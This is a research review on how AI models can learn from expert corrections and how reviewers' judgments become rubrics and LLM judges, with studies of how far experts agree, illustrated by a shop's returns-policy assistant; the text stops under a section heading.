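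Finding an entry doesn't guarantee a good answer, so an LLM judge checked whether the answers fully reflected the user's correction. With plain entries, 52.2% did, compared with 73.4% with INO. The judge's decisions matched human labels well (kappa above 0.80). However, 11.6% of the answers with INO lost important content that the original answer got right, compared with 15.6% with plain entries.

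All these comparisons are between ways of writing an entry. To test whether the entries help at all, the researchers hid them from a random 20% of users for five days. For questions likely to bring up an entry, they compared the change in these users' thumbs-up ratings since the previous week with the change among everyone else. Hiding the entries reduced positive ratings by 11.44% relative to the other users' trend (p = 0.055). If the entries made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 5.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. This result, from five days of voluntary ratings, suggests that the entries improve satisfaction, but the paper's claim that the experiment shows this is too strong.

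### Editing the document itself

If the shop adds an entry about December, its returns page will still give 30 days for everything, and the assistant may find both. Hazoom and colleagues accept this conflict because the documents belong to the customer, and changing one sentence can break a multi-step procedure. An owner can also delete a separate entry without changing anything else, for instance when the rule goes out of date.

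*STACKFEED* (Kirtania, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) edits the original documents instead, partly because adding a new document can leave an outdated one in place. A critic model takes wrong answers and the feedback on them, attributes the errors to specific documents, and groups similar problems. A separate editing agent for each document then changes, adds or deletes passages. The system tries several sets of edits, scores each by how well the assistant then answers a batch of questions, and continues from the promising ones.

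In one example, a program the assistant wrote in Pony, a little-used programming language, didn't compile. It lacked the question mark that Pony requires after any call that might fail, a rule the documentation on arrays didn't explain. The system added a section about this rule. With GPT-4.1, accuracy on new Pony questions rose from 35.4% to 45.6%. Accuracy also rose from 34.6% to 57.6% for a modified version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and from 30.9% to 43.0% for questions about news articles with outdated facts.

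The edited documents did not always read well. An LLM judge rated how well the edits fitted their documents on a scale from 1 to 5. Edits to the programming documentation averaged 3.7 to 4.7, but those to the news articles averaged 1 to 2.3. Kirtania and colleagues say this is natural when the facts of an article change. It is still a problem for the shop, because its returns page also contains facts that change and customers have to read it.

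The "expert" in the Pony example was a compiler, which can check every edit automatically. The shop can't ask its support employee to judge a new batch of answers each time the system tries another wording. It would need an LLM judge or saved test questions, which could have the same gaps as the documents. STACKFEED also depends on the assistant finding the right document, which is the problem INO was built to solve. For a single missing rule, it is probably simpler to have the page's owner add a sentence and then use INO's kind of test to check whether the assistant finds it.

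### A memory of past corrections

Some corrections are style preferences that don't belong in a help article for customers. For example, the support employee may shorten every reply and remove the apologies. A system can store these preferences in memory and add the relevant ones to later prompts.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that learned from users' edits. After each edit, an LLM wrote a short description of the preference that would explain it, such as a liking for bullet points. The system stored this description with a numerical representation of the document. For a new document, it found up to five similar earlier ones, merged their descriptions and added the result to the prompt. The model's weights never changed. Gao and colleagues thought retraining a model for each user would cost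 too much and might undo the safety properties that developers had tested before release. Users can also read and change the written descriptions.

In a 200-round test, GPT-4 played a user with hidden preferences. A system that tried to infer those preferences needed 31% less editing for summaries and 73% less for emails than a system that learned nothing. When the researchers told the model the preferences, editing fell by 86% and 94%, so the system had inferred only part of what the user wanted.

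The failure of another version may be the most useful result for a company. This version kept a single description of the user's preferences and applied it to every document, although the user wanted different styles for different kinds of document. On summaries, this led to 20% more editing than when the system learned nothing, so even a valid correction can do harm if the system applies it too widely.

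Later work kept a readable memory but asked experts to write down what they wanted, so the system didn't have to infer it from edits. Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* describes the method behind its Knowledge Assistant, a product for building chatbots over company documents (InfoQ, 2025). In its example, an assistant recommends a function for finding the week of a date. The function works in several versions of the database language SQL, but not in PostgreSQL, which the company uses. An expert comments that answers should be compatible with PostgreSQL.

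The system then has to determine which later questions the comment applies to. The comment should affect any question about SQL but not one about drawing charts. Databricks stores all comments and retrieves the relevant ones for each new question. The system must also determine which of its parts to change. When someone later asks how to find the difference between two dates, the comment changes both the search query, so that it looks for PostgreSQL documentation, and the instructions for writing the answer. Databricks considers it brittle to pack every instruction into one large prompt instead, and Gao and colleagues' failed version gives that view some support.

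Databricks reports that at most 32 comments raised the share of answers meeting the experts' expectations from 11.7% to nearly 80% on new questions about its own documentation. The company's researchers wrote the comments from a list of expectations they had defined beforehand, and an LLM judge scored the answers against expectations of the same kind. The test shows that a few comments can convey a small, consistent set of preferences, but comments from a dozen busy reviewers are unlikely to be as consistent.

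### How quickly and how reliably memory works

*Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes two measures for comparing a memory with retraining. Correction lag is the time between receiving feedback and consistently giving corrected answers. Post-feedback performance is accuracy on later questions that need the same correction.

Their system, PatchRAG, stores each correction as a question, a corrected answer and a supporting passage. When a new question q arrives, it gives each stored correction a score:

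score = λ × similarity(q, stored question) + (1 − λ) × similarity(q, supporting passage)

Here λ is between 0 and 1, and the researchers set it to 0.5. The score includes the first term because questions often look more like each other than like the document that answers them. "Can I still send back a Christmas present?" has few words in common with a returns policy, but it resembles an earlier customer's question. PatchRAG puts the highest-scoring corrections in the prompt, so a correction can take effect on the next question.

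The researchers compared PatchRAG with fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the corrections. Averaged over three sets of general-knowledge questions, accuracy rose from 52.6 to 62.3 with PatchRAG and from 52.5 to 57.3 with the best fine-tuning method. Cutting the fine-tuning short reduced the lag but made the answers worse.

The comparison's design favored memory over training, because every test question had a matching correction in memory. No experts took part, and GPT-4 wrote each "expert" correction by rewording a test question and answering it from the relevant passage. A real company will have corrections for only a small part of what people ask, and training might do better on the rest.

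Bang and colleagues also deliberately made the corrections worse. On Natural Questions, one of the three sets, accuracy rose from 36.2 before the expert corrections to 49.2 after them when the system found the supporting passages automatically.

| Quality of the stored corrections | Accuracy on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| All answers right | 49.2 |
| A quarter wrong | 48.7 |
| Half wrong | 44.1 |
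| Three quarters wrong | 37.2 |
| A right and a wrong answer for the same question | 43.9 |
| A long explanation that only implies the answer | 34.7 |

A few wrong corrections did little damage, which is reassuring because reviewers are sometimes mistaken. Vague corrections were worse than no expert corrections, both on this set and on one of the other two. This is a good reason to turn comments into explicit statements before storing them, as INO does. Contradictory corrections also lowered accuracy, and Bang and colleagues expect that a growing memory will need a way to reconcile them.

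### The model's weights

Retraining is slower, taking weeks even in the faster process that Zhao and colleagues tested at Airbnb. It makes more sense for behavior that recurs across thousands of cases than for a rule the shop could add to a page the same day.

Misra and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the 2024 work on edits, went on to study how to train on edits directly. They collected 10,000 simulated edits of emails and 20,000 of summaries, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on them. Some simulated users fixed everything they disliked, while others fixed only some of it each time. The table shows how much editing the trained models' drafts then needed from a thorough user, as a fraction of the draft's length (lower is better):

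| Training method | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitate the edited draft | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Prefer the edited draft to the original | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Combine both in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switch between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

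As expected, imitation improved summaries a lot when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. Training on preferences worked well for emails, but for summaries with thorough edits it was worse than no training. A company can't easily tell in advance which of these cases applies to it.

Switching between models is a hedge against this. The company trains all three and lets reviewers' edits show which one to use. For each new draft, the system picks the model with the lowest value of

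C/N − α × √(log t / N)

where N is the number of times it has used that model, C is the total editing those drafts needed, t is the number of the current draft and α controls how much it experiments. Suppose α is 0.1 and the system is about to write draft 105. One model has averaged 0.40 over 100 drafts and scores 0.38. Another has averaged 0.45 over only four drafts and scores 0.34, so the system tries it again, since four drafts say little about how good it is. This method was rarely the best in any one setting, but it had the smallest worst-case shortfall, narrowly ahead of the combined model. The result held when a different language model played the user at test time.

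Training can also use comments that don't contain a finished answer. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method based on the observation that a model often answers well once it has seen the user's reply. If the employee writes that December orders have 60 days, the method gives the same model her message along with the original question and records which words the model is now likely to write. It then trains the model to produce those words without seeing the message. The method needs no reward model or ranked pairs of answers, so it takes few resources to run on ordinary conversations.

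A wrong correction is harder to undo in a retrained model than in a knowledge base. If the December extension turned out to apply only to members of the shop's loyalty scheme, the shop could fix a knowledge-base entry in a minute and check the answer. A retrained model has no entry to edit. The shop could restore last month's version, losing every other improvement since, or train again without the bad examples and test whether the mistake had gone.

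## How do reviewers' judgments become a standard for acceptable output?

Corrections fix particular mistakes, but most of the shop's replies will go out without anyone checking them. To know whether those replies are acceptable, the shop needs a standard that a new employee or an LLM judge could apply. People find out part of what they want by looking at outputs, so having the support team write a rubric before grading any replies tends to fail.

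### Grading changes the criteria

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers turn their judgments into automatic checks. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, which the developer can edit. GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, some as short programs and some as instructions for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the developer marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

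The measure of fit uses two quantities. Coverage (C) is the share of bad outputs that a check catches, and the false failure rate (F) is the share of good outputs that it wrongly fails:

alignment = 2 × C × (1 − F) / (C + 1 − F)

A check that fails every output catches all the bad ones, but F is then 1 and the score is 0.

Shankar and colleagues tested EvalGen on two tasks. Two of them first graded every output by hand, then gave EvalGen only 16 of the grades for each task. On product descriptions, its checks caught 73% of the bad outputs but also failed 39% of the good ones. An automatic tool that chose its own criteria caught 49% of the bad outputs and failed the same share of good ones. On facts extracted from medical calls, EvalGen's checks caught only 9 of 27 bad outputs, no better than the automatic tool. Current models would probably write better checks, but the more lasting result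 came from watching people use EvalGen.

Nine practitioners, including software engineers and consultants, each had up to 40 minutes to build checks for a model that listed the well-known people and things in tweets. Two began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to pass outputs that were mostly proper nouns. Participants also added criteria when they saw kinds of mistakes they hadn't imagined. Five of the nine both added new criteria and reinterpreted old ones.

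People need criteria to grade outputs, but the act of grading can also change those criteria, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some participants in their study went back and changed earlier grades. Another twice failed an output they thought was fine, to stay consistent with their earlier grades, so those labels reflected a standard they no longer held.

All nine participants wanted no hashtags in the output, but they didn't all mean the same thing. If a tweet said "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. EvalGen gave both a check that searched for the symbol, which worked only for the second.

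The researchers doubt that people would settle on fixed criteria even with more time, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt produces new outputs. That is plausible, but the sessions were too short to confirm it. None of the nine participants was a domain reviewer, and nobody's work depended on the tweets. The shop's support employee had handled many returns before she saw her first AI draft, so more of her standard should already be settled.

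### Do experts' standards change too?

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked domain experts, five dietitians and five math teachers, to read three prompts each, such as a request for weight-loss advice, and write criteria for a good answer. The experts then read three models' answers to each prompt and revised or added criteria. Ten lay users and five LLMs did the same.

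From the prompt alone, dietitians wrote criteria that limited added sugar in breakfast cereals and set minimum amounts of protein. Lay users cared more about clear layout and plain language, and the LLMs' criteria mostly restated the prompt. In one case, an LLM's criterion required an answer to explain the glycemic index, while a dietitian's required it to avoid the term. The LLMs were 2024 models with minimal instructions, so current ones would probably write better criteria.

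Seeing the answers changed what the experts asked for. The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable wording beforehand and an average of 4.2 afterwards. They also wrote fewer new criteria about follow-up questions and personalization. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the answers may have narrowed their focus, though the dietitians also had no need to repeat criteria they had already written.

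Some of the changes clearly improved the standard. When an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule against both. Other changes copied features of the answers. After one answer opened by calling a product a poor choice, a dietitian asked for every answer to give its verdict right away. That may be a good rule, but it is hard to tell whether she wanted it or asked for it only because she had seen it. Across all three groups, criteria became more alike as people and models wrote about features they could see in the answers. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is real criteria drift or something closer to overfitting, where a standard fits a few examples too closely.

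For a company, this question matters more than whether criteria drift happens at all. Suppose the shop's employee reads 50 drafts and none mentions who pays for return postage. She might realise that customers need to know and add a criterion, or she might get used to the omission and stop marking it as a fault. Both are criteria drift, but in the second case the standard comes to describe whatever the model already does. The tweet graders who went from "all" to "most" may have dropped a rule that was too strict or started accepting worse output.

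Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their main criteria before seeing any outputs, then review outputs slowly for errors and omissions. They haven't tested this workflow in practice, or whether the resulting criteria give more reliable scores. One EvalGen participant wanted the opposite order, with everyone looking at 20 or more examples first. A company can reasonably do both by writing down what it already knows, then looking at outputs and recording a reason for each change to the criteria. Customers' repeated questions about postage would justify changing a rubric, but "the model never does this" is a bad reason to drop a criterion.

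### Letting a model propose the criteria

A model can also look through the outputs and suggest what separates good ones from bad ones. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, built Attune, a tool that does this for numerical scores. In their motivating example, from emergency triage, an LLM gave the highest severity score both to a child with no pulse and to a child who was breathing, had a pulse and made eye contact. Clinicians gave the second child 2 out of 4, and the LLM's output didn't explain why it had scored the two the same.

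Attune has an LLM compare about a quarter of the possible pairs of texts and give reasons for each choice. It merges these reasons into a list of criteria, searches for the set of scores that contradicts as few of the comparisons as possible, and describes each score in readable rules. A user can delete a criterion, drag a text to a different score or type an instruction, and Attune recalculates all the scores. One participant found a lease with a penalty of 100,000 per day and had Attune give every such lease a score of 1.

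The researchers compared Attune with ordinary scoring prompts on three datasets that experts had already scored. The table shows how often each method gave exactly the experts' score:

| | Triage | Student essays | Product search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 12% | 54% |
| Attune | 60% | 18% | 56% |
| Prompt with the dataset's written rubric | 78% | 41% | 56% |
| Attune with the dataset's written rubric | 86% | 58% | 62% |

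Attune did better in every column, but on triage and essays the written rubric made more difference than the tool. Criteria drawn from the outputs are a poor substitute for a good standard that experts have already written.

Eight experts in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation then used Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. Most added or deleted a few criteria near the start and rarely returned to the list. This looks like the opposite of what happened with EvalGen. Attune's list may have been better from the start, because it came from the whole collection of texts. But some participants added a criterion, saw that no text met it, and took this as a sign that Attune's list was complete.

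That inference is unsafe. If none of the shop's replies mentions postage, a criterion about postage will be false for every reply, yet that omission is the fault the shop would want to find. Attune can propose criteria only about features that appear in the texts, so it is weakest on things that are always missing. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that the list may be incomplete and warn that tidy criteria and rules can create a false sense of objectivity.

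### From written reasons to a judge

The usual procedure in companies is simpler and begins with an expert's own verdicts. hamel.dev's *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* is a guide by Hamel Husain, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up evaluations. He calls his method critique shadowing:

1. The company picks one principal expert whose judgment counts, such as a lawyer for a contract assistant or the head of customer service for a support chatbot.
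2. Developers collect varied cases, including awkward ones like an order number that doesn't exist, and run them through the system.
3. The expert passes or fails each output and writes down why. Husain starts with about 30 cases and continues until new ones stop revealing new kinds of failure.
4. Developers fix the obvious faults, then write a prompt for an LLM judge that includes general guidelines and examples of the expert's verdicts and reasons.
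5. They compare the judge's verdicts with the expert's and revise the prompt until the two agree well enough.
6. They run the judge on unseen cases and sort the failures by cause.

Husain prefers pass or fail to a 1-to-5 scale because nobody can say what separates a 3 from a 4, and because a forced choice makes the expert decide what matters. The expert's written reason adds the detail that a pass or fail leaves out. It should be full enough for a new employee to understand, but Husain finds that people often write too little.

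His main example is Honeycomb, a software-monitoring company whose assistant turns plain-English requests into database queries. A user asked for the slowest trace (the record of one request as it passes through a system). The assistant's query looked up the longest duration but didn't group the results by trace. The judge's prompt includes this query as an example, labeled "bad", with an explanation that the user would see the maximum duration over time, not which trace was slowest. The label alone would have left the judge to infer what was wrong with a query that looks sensible.

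Teams can turn reviewers' reasons into a rubric by writing one criterion for several reasons that share a principle. Suppose the shop's expert fails one reply for missing the December extension and another for applying the 30-day limit to a faulty item. The shop could write one criterion, "applies the exceptions to the 30-day limit", and keep both replies as examples. The criterion also covers exceptions that neither reply involved, and the examples clarify its meaning.

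At Honeycomb, the judge agreed with the company's expert, Phillip Carter, on more than 90% of queries after three rounds. About half of the queries were bad, so the judge couldn't have reached that figure by passing everything. But Husain had sent Carter the judge's verdicts and critiques along with the queries, so some of the agreement may have come from Carter shifting his judgments towards the judge's. Carter said that reading the judge's reasoning had shown him he was inconsistent on some edge cases. That helps to settle the standard, but a fair test would require Carter to grade new queries without seeing the judge's answers.

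Databricks' *Align LLM judges with human feedback* describes a more automated version in MLflow, software for tracking and evaluating AI systems. An LLM judge grades records of the application's past runs, experts correct its grades and explain why, and MLflow creates a new judge from their corrections. Databricks recommends 50 to 100 records, though it considers 10 enough for reasonable results. It also recommends that at least 30% be poor outputs, so the judge has enough failures to learn from.

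Databricks, the vendor, claims that this improves agreement with human assessments by 30 to 50 percent over the original judge, but it cites no study. It is also unclear whether the gain is relative or in percentage points. If the original judge agreed with experts on 60% of cases, a relative gain of 30% would bring it to 78%, while a gain of 30 percentage points would bring it to 90%.

Husain recommends having a single expert do the grading for consistency, while Databricks recommends several so that the judge reflects different views. A company with several experts has to decide what to do when they disagree. Databricks' sample code for testing the new judge counts only the first human label on each case, so the result doesn't show any disagreement.

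### Testing the judge on new cases

A judge may do well on the cases its developers used to write its prompt and badly on others, so they need to set some labeled cases aside. Suppose the shop's expert grades 200 such replies without seeing the judge's verdicts:

| | Judge fails | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert fails | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Expert passes | 4 | 176 | 180 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

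The judge and the expert agree on 188 of the 200 replies, or 94%, but a judge that passed everything would have agreed on 90%. Husain recommends looking at precision and recall instead when failures are rare. Precision is the share of the judge's fails that the expert also failed, here 12 of 16, or 75%. Recall is the share of the expert's fails that the judge caught, here 12 of 20, or 60%, so the judge passed the other 8 bad replies.

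Even that estimate is rough, because it depends on only 20 bad replies. The 95% interval for recall runs from about 39% to 78%. The shop could narrow the interval by adding more bad replies to the test, but it would then have to calculate precision separately, because precision depends on how common bad replies are in ordinary use.

### Can a judge stand in for the experts?

Early results were discouraging. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to choose the better of two answers to questions in their fields. LLM judges agreed with the dietitians 68% of the time and with the psychologists 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because models have improved a great deal since, and the study used general-purpose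 judges not fitted to the experts' labels.

Expert labels are expensive, so one alternative is to use several LLM judges and trust their grades when they agree. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested a version of this idea in October 2026. They had five LLM judges grade outputs with existing rubrics and looked for the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. One of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, also rewrote those clauses to make them clearer, without being shown any human grades.

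On a set of news summaries that three experts had rated, agreement among the judges rose from an alpha of 0.577 to 0.646, a gain of 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092). Rewriting the same number of other clauses had almost no effect, so the method found the wording that made the judges disagree. But agreement with the experts didn't detectably change. Kendall's tau, which measures how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items, went from 0.501 to 0.494 (95% interval for the change −0.037 to 0.021), so a small gain is possible but a large one is unlikely.

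On medical conversations and chat replies, the edits did not clearly change either kind of agreement. On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after editing the disputed clauses than after editing the others, but each difference could be due to chance.

Han and Kim's explanation is convincing. A model that rewrites an unclear clause has to choose one of several possible readings without knowing which one the human raters had in mind. In the tweet task, an editor could have settled the disagreement over hashtags by excluding every name that appeared in a hashtag. The judges would then have agreed, but the participant who wanted Nike listed would have been worse off. Han and Kim suggest using judges' disagreements to find unclear clauses, and a few human labels to decide what those clauses should mean.

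Their preliminary checks also turned up a simpler problem with rubrics. One medical criterion passes a response only if it does *not* ask the user for more information. A judge correctly explained that a response failed because it asked follow-up questions, but then marked the criterion as met. It seems wise to word criteria so that "met" always means the output is good.

The experiment had no fitted judges, and the editor was itself one of the five judges, with two more from the same model family. But Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, had found a similar pattern in June with a different method. They took 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages, each of which three people had rated, and had five LLMs rate them too. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters:

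| What they rated | Two people | Two LLMs | An LLM and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer met the task's requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Whether the language was acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contained made-up content | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

When raters could check an answer against clear requirements, agreement between an LLM and a person was 88% as high as agreement between two people. This ratio fell to 58% for language and 66% for made-up content, the two measures that Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective. The LLMs still agreed with each other about as much as people did, so someone who saw only the LLMs' scores could not have detected the drop.

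Mukherjee and colleagues extrapolate that no number of the LLMs they tested, averaged together, would match a human reviewer on either language or made-up content, because averaging removes each LLM's random errors but not the errors they share. They compared each LLM with the average of two people and used the third person as a benchmark. On the language measure, their results imply a correlation of about 0.25 for one LLM, 0.38 for the average of five and 0.43 for the third person. For made-up content, the figures are about 0.29, 0.41 and 0.44.

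That is probably right, but the remaining gap is small, and their stark conclusion about consensus somewhat obscures how much averaging helped. But the benchmark was a single person, and an average of several people would have been a higher standard.

Mukherjee and colleagues also trained three open models on human ratings of health advice. Training widened the models' range of scores from much narrower than people's to about as wide, but raised their average correlation with human ratings only from 0.08 to 0.13. The best result, 0.18, came from a trained model that also had human-rated examples in its prompt, which gives some support to Husain's practice of including the expert's own cases. The health data didn't identify individual raters, so the researchers couldn't measure how well people agreed with each other. If that agreement was also low, 0.18 may be a better result than it appears.

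The shop should therefore compare its judge with people, and preferably people with one another. If two experts agree on only 80% of replies, the shop can't reasonably demand 95% agreement from the judge. With a single principal expert, as in Husain's method, the shop has no measure of agreement between experts to use as a benchmark.

There is little direct evidence on how well a fitted judge can replace experts inside a company. Honeycomb is one favorable case, but its test was generous, and Databricks doesn't explain its figure. I would guess that a fitted judge can safely take over criteria with a checkable answer, such as whether a reply gives the right time limit, and the Indian-language results suggest the same. Experts would still need to grade regular samples for tone and for whether an exception is fair.

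### What a rubric leaves out, and when to reopen it

Experts often weigh the same fact differently in different cases, which a list of criteria captures badly. An emergency surgeon who tried Attune wanted altered consciousness to count for more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury. But a teaching assistant scoring essays found such conditional rules unnatural and wanted to add and subtract points. Failure is also less acceptable on some criteria than on others. One EvalGen participant wanted to mark some criteria as ones an output must always meet, and an average over all criteria would hide a failure on one of those.

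In the study of dietitians and teachers, Szymanski and colleagues found that participants occasionally left a criterion broad deliberately, to mark a point that people should discuss. If the shop's rubric tells staff to use discretion with returns that are a few days late, a precise cutoff would make the judge more consistent but remove that discretion. It makes more sense to send those cases to a person.

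Husain repeats the expert's review at regular intervals and after important changes, such as a new model. After the first two rounds he concentrates on known kinds of error, but he always includes some random cases so that the expert keeps seeing new kinds. The shop should also reopen its rubric when the returns policy changes, when experts keep editing replies that the judge passed, or when they fail replies for reasons the rubric doesn't cover. It probably needs to schedule these reviews, because Attune's users seldom revisited their criteria without being reminded.

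After changing the rubric, the shop has to regrade its old examples. If it added the postage criterion in March but kept February's labels, the judge's prompt would contain some replies that passed without mentioning postage and others that failed for the same omission.

Regrading also keeps the shop from misreading its results. If the failure rate rises from 8% in February to 12% in March, the replies may have become worse or the standard stricter. The shop can find out by applying the new rubric to February's replies. If 11% of them now fail, only about one point of the increase comes from the replies. Keeping the same replies with the expert's labels also lets the shop check whether a later version of the judge still grades as the expert would.

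## How far do qualified reviewers agree?

A company that fits its judge to one principal expert's verdicts gets that person's standard. Whether another expert would have produced a similar judge depends on how far experts agree. In studies across medicine, law, finance and counselling where several experts graded the same outputs, agreement ranged from strong to worse than chance.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

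Jafari and colleagues wrote messages like those people send to chatbots about depression, psychosis, addiction and other problems. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the person described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 produced 90 replies each. Three certified psychiatrists rated all 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight factors, without knowing which model wrote each reply. They used a rubric describing the points on each scale, and had spent 90 minutes beforehand practising on other replies and discussing where they differed.

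| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
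| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

For a single psychiatrist, no factor came near the usual minimum of 0.40. Even correctness, meaning whether a reply fits the clinical evidence, reached only 0.204.

The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies where mistakes would be most dangerous. On replies that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, each psychiatrist's rating differed from the mean of all three by an average of 0.598 points. The figure was 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. Jafari and colleagues call suicide and self-harm the most disputed topics, but in their data the figure was marginally higher, at 0.602, for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations. The gap between suicide and ADHD is probably real (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256), but it is small on a five-point scale, and the psychiatrists disagreed a good deal on every topic.

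They also disagreed in a consistent direction. On boundaries, meaning how clearly a reply stated the limits of an AI, Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while Expert A's ratings ranged from 3 to 5. Of the 170 replies that A rated 4, C rated 163 as 2. The negative alpha comes from this large, nearly constant gap. The two weren't ranking replies in opposite orders, because C hardly distinguished between them.

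In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings. Expert C gave a high score for boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, because a chatbot can't know how isolated someone is or whom they could consult. Expert A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. In general, A looked first for anything that could hurt the user, B worried that a safe but cold reply would make someone close the chat and never try again, and C put most weight on the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three hold coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that more training would not remove the disagreement.

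That is convincing for boundaries but less so for the other factors. No psychiatrist rated the same reply twice, so the study can't show how much of the disagreement came from stable views and how much from individual inconsistency. With only one psychiatrist for each philosophy, it is also hard to tell a philosophy from a personal habit.

Even the dispute over boundaries combines two questions: whether the reply discloses that it comes from an AI, and whether it should have to. All three reviewers could presumably have agreed on the first. A rubric limited to that question would probably have produced high agreement and left the second to whoever sets the policy.

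### What separates high agreement from low

Experts agree more when they judge concrete items. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 finance and law tasks from 182 professionals, who also wrote 10 to 30 criteria for grading the answers to each task. Every criterion had to cover one point, have a yes-or-no answer and contain all the information a grader would need. Two experts marked which criteria the answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met on 101 tasks, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.589.

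When other experts checked the criteria, they accepted 93.9% as valid. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second isn't corrected for chance and people usually approve a colleague's finished criterion. Still, professionals can evidently accept the criteria and then disagree about whether a particular answer meets them.

Qualified reviewers disagree partly because answers often imply things without stating them. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two groups of Chinese physicians on 82,500 yes-or-no decisions about whether medical answers met set criteria. It measured agreement with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall separately for "met" and "not met" and averages the two, so that 1 is perfect. Across 11 models, agreement averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837. Many of the answers that divided the physicians were broadly plausible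 but left something implicit, such as when to seek emergency care or which drugs to avoid. One physician may credit a point that another thinks the answer never made. A criterion can prevent this by specifying whether an implied point counts.

A reference answer helps even more. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025), two groups of licensed Korean lawyers graded models' predictions of how a court would rule in 44 cases. In one example, the beneficiary of an insurance policy sues for payment, and the outcome depends on whether the death was sudden, fortuitous and external. The lawyers received a list of such issues with the court's conclusion on each, taken from the real judgment. They checked whether the model had raised each issue and reached the same conclusion. Their scores agreed with an alpha of 0.87.

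This is the strongest agreement in any of these studies, but the task was the easiest to agree on. Half of the points depended on whether the model had predicted the court's final order. Lee and colleagues also left out cases in which the judge has discretion, such as how long a prison sentence should be. Lawyers who had to assess a prison sentence without knowing the court's decision might disagree as much as the psychiatrists did. A refund reply involves both kinds of question, since the returns policy settles the time limit but not whether a loyal customer deserves an exception.

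Agreement can vary widely within a single set of replies. In *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026), two clinically trained raters coded 60 of GPT-5.6's replies to people who were venting or asking for advice on Reddit. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.80 for how much a reply soothed the user, 0.69 for how much it offered another way of seeing the situation, and 0.40 for how far it endorsed the user's own version of events. Raters can see comfort in the wording, but they have to infer whether a sympathetic reply has also accepted a one-sided story. With only 60 replies, the estimates are rough, and the interval for endorsement runs from 0.04 to 0.64.

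Clinical training did seem to help. Lay raters were much less consistent, with an ICC of 0.08 for endorsement and below 0.30 for the other two. A majority of them noticed only 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked.

Sometimes reviewers disagree because there is almost nothing to rate. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026), 15 counselling experts scored 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, without a calibration session. The ICC for a single expert was 0.20 to 0.26 on four of five measures, but only 0.03 on the fifth, which was how well the counsellor handled a client's arguments against changing. The simulated clients hardly ever resisted, so the experts had little to score. The shop would have the same problem if it asked staff to rate how well its assistant calms angry customers,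 using a sample with no angry customers.

Experts can agree on overall quality as well as on details. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), pairs of experts judging literature reviews reached an agreement of 0.861 on overall utility. Although this figure is raw, it suggests that a broad question can work if the experts want the same thing from a document.

### How 92% consensus can sit beside an alpha of 0.34

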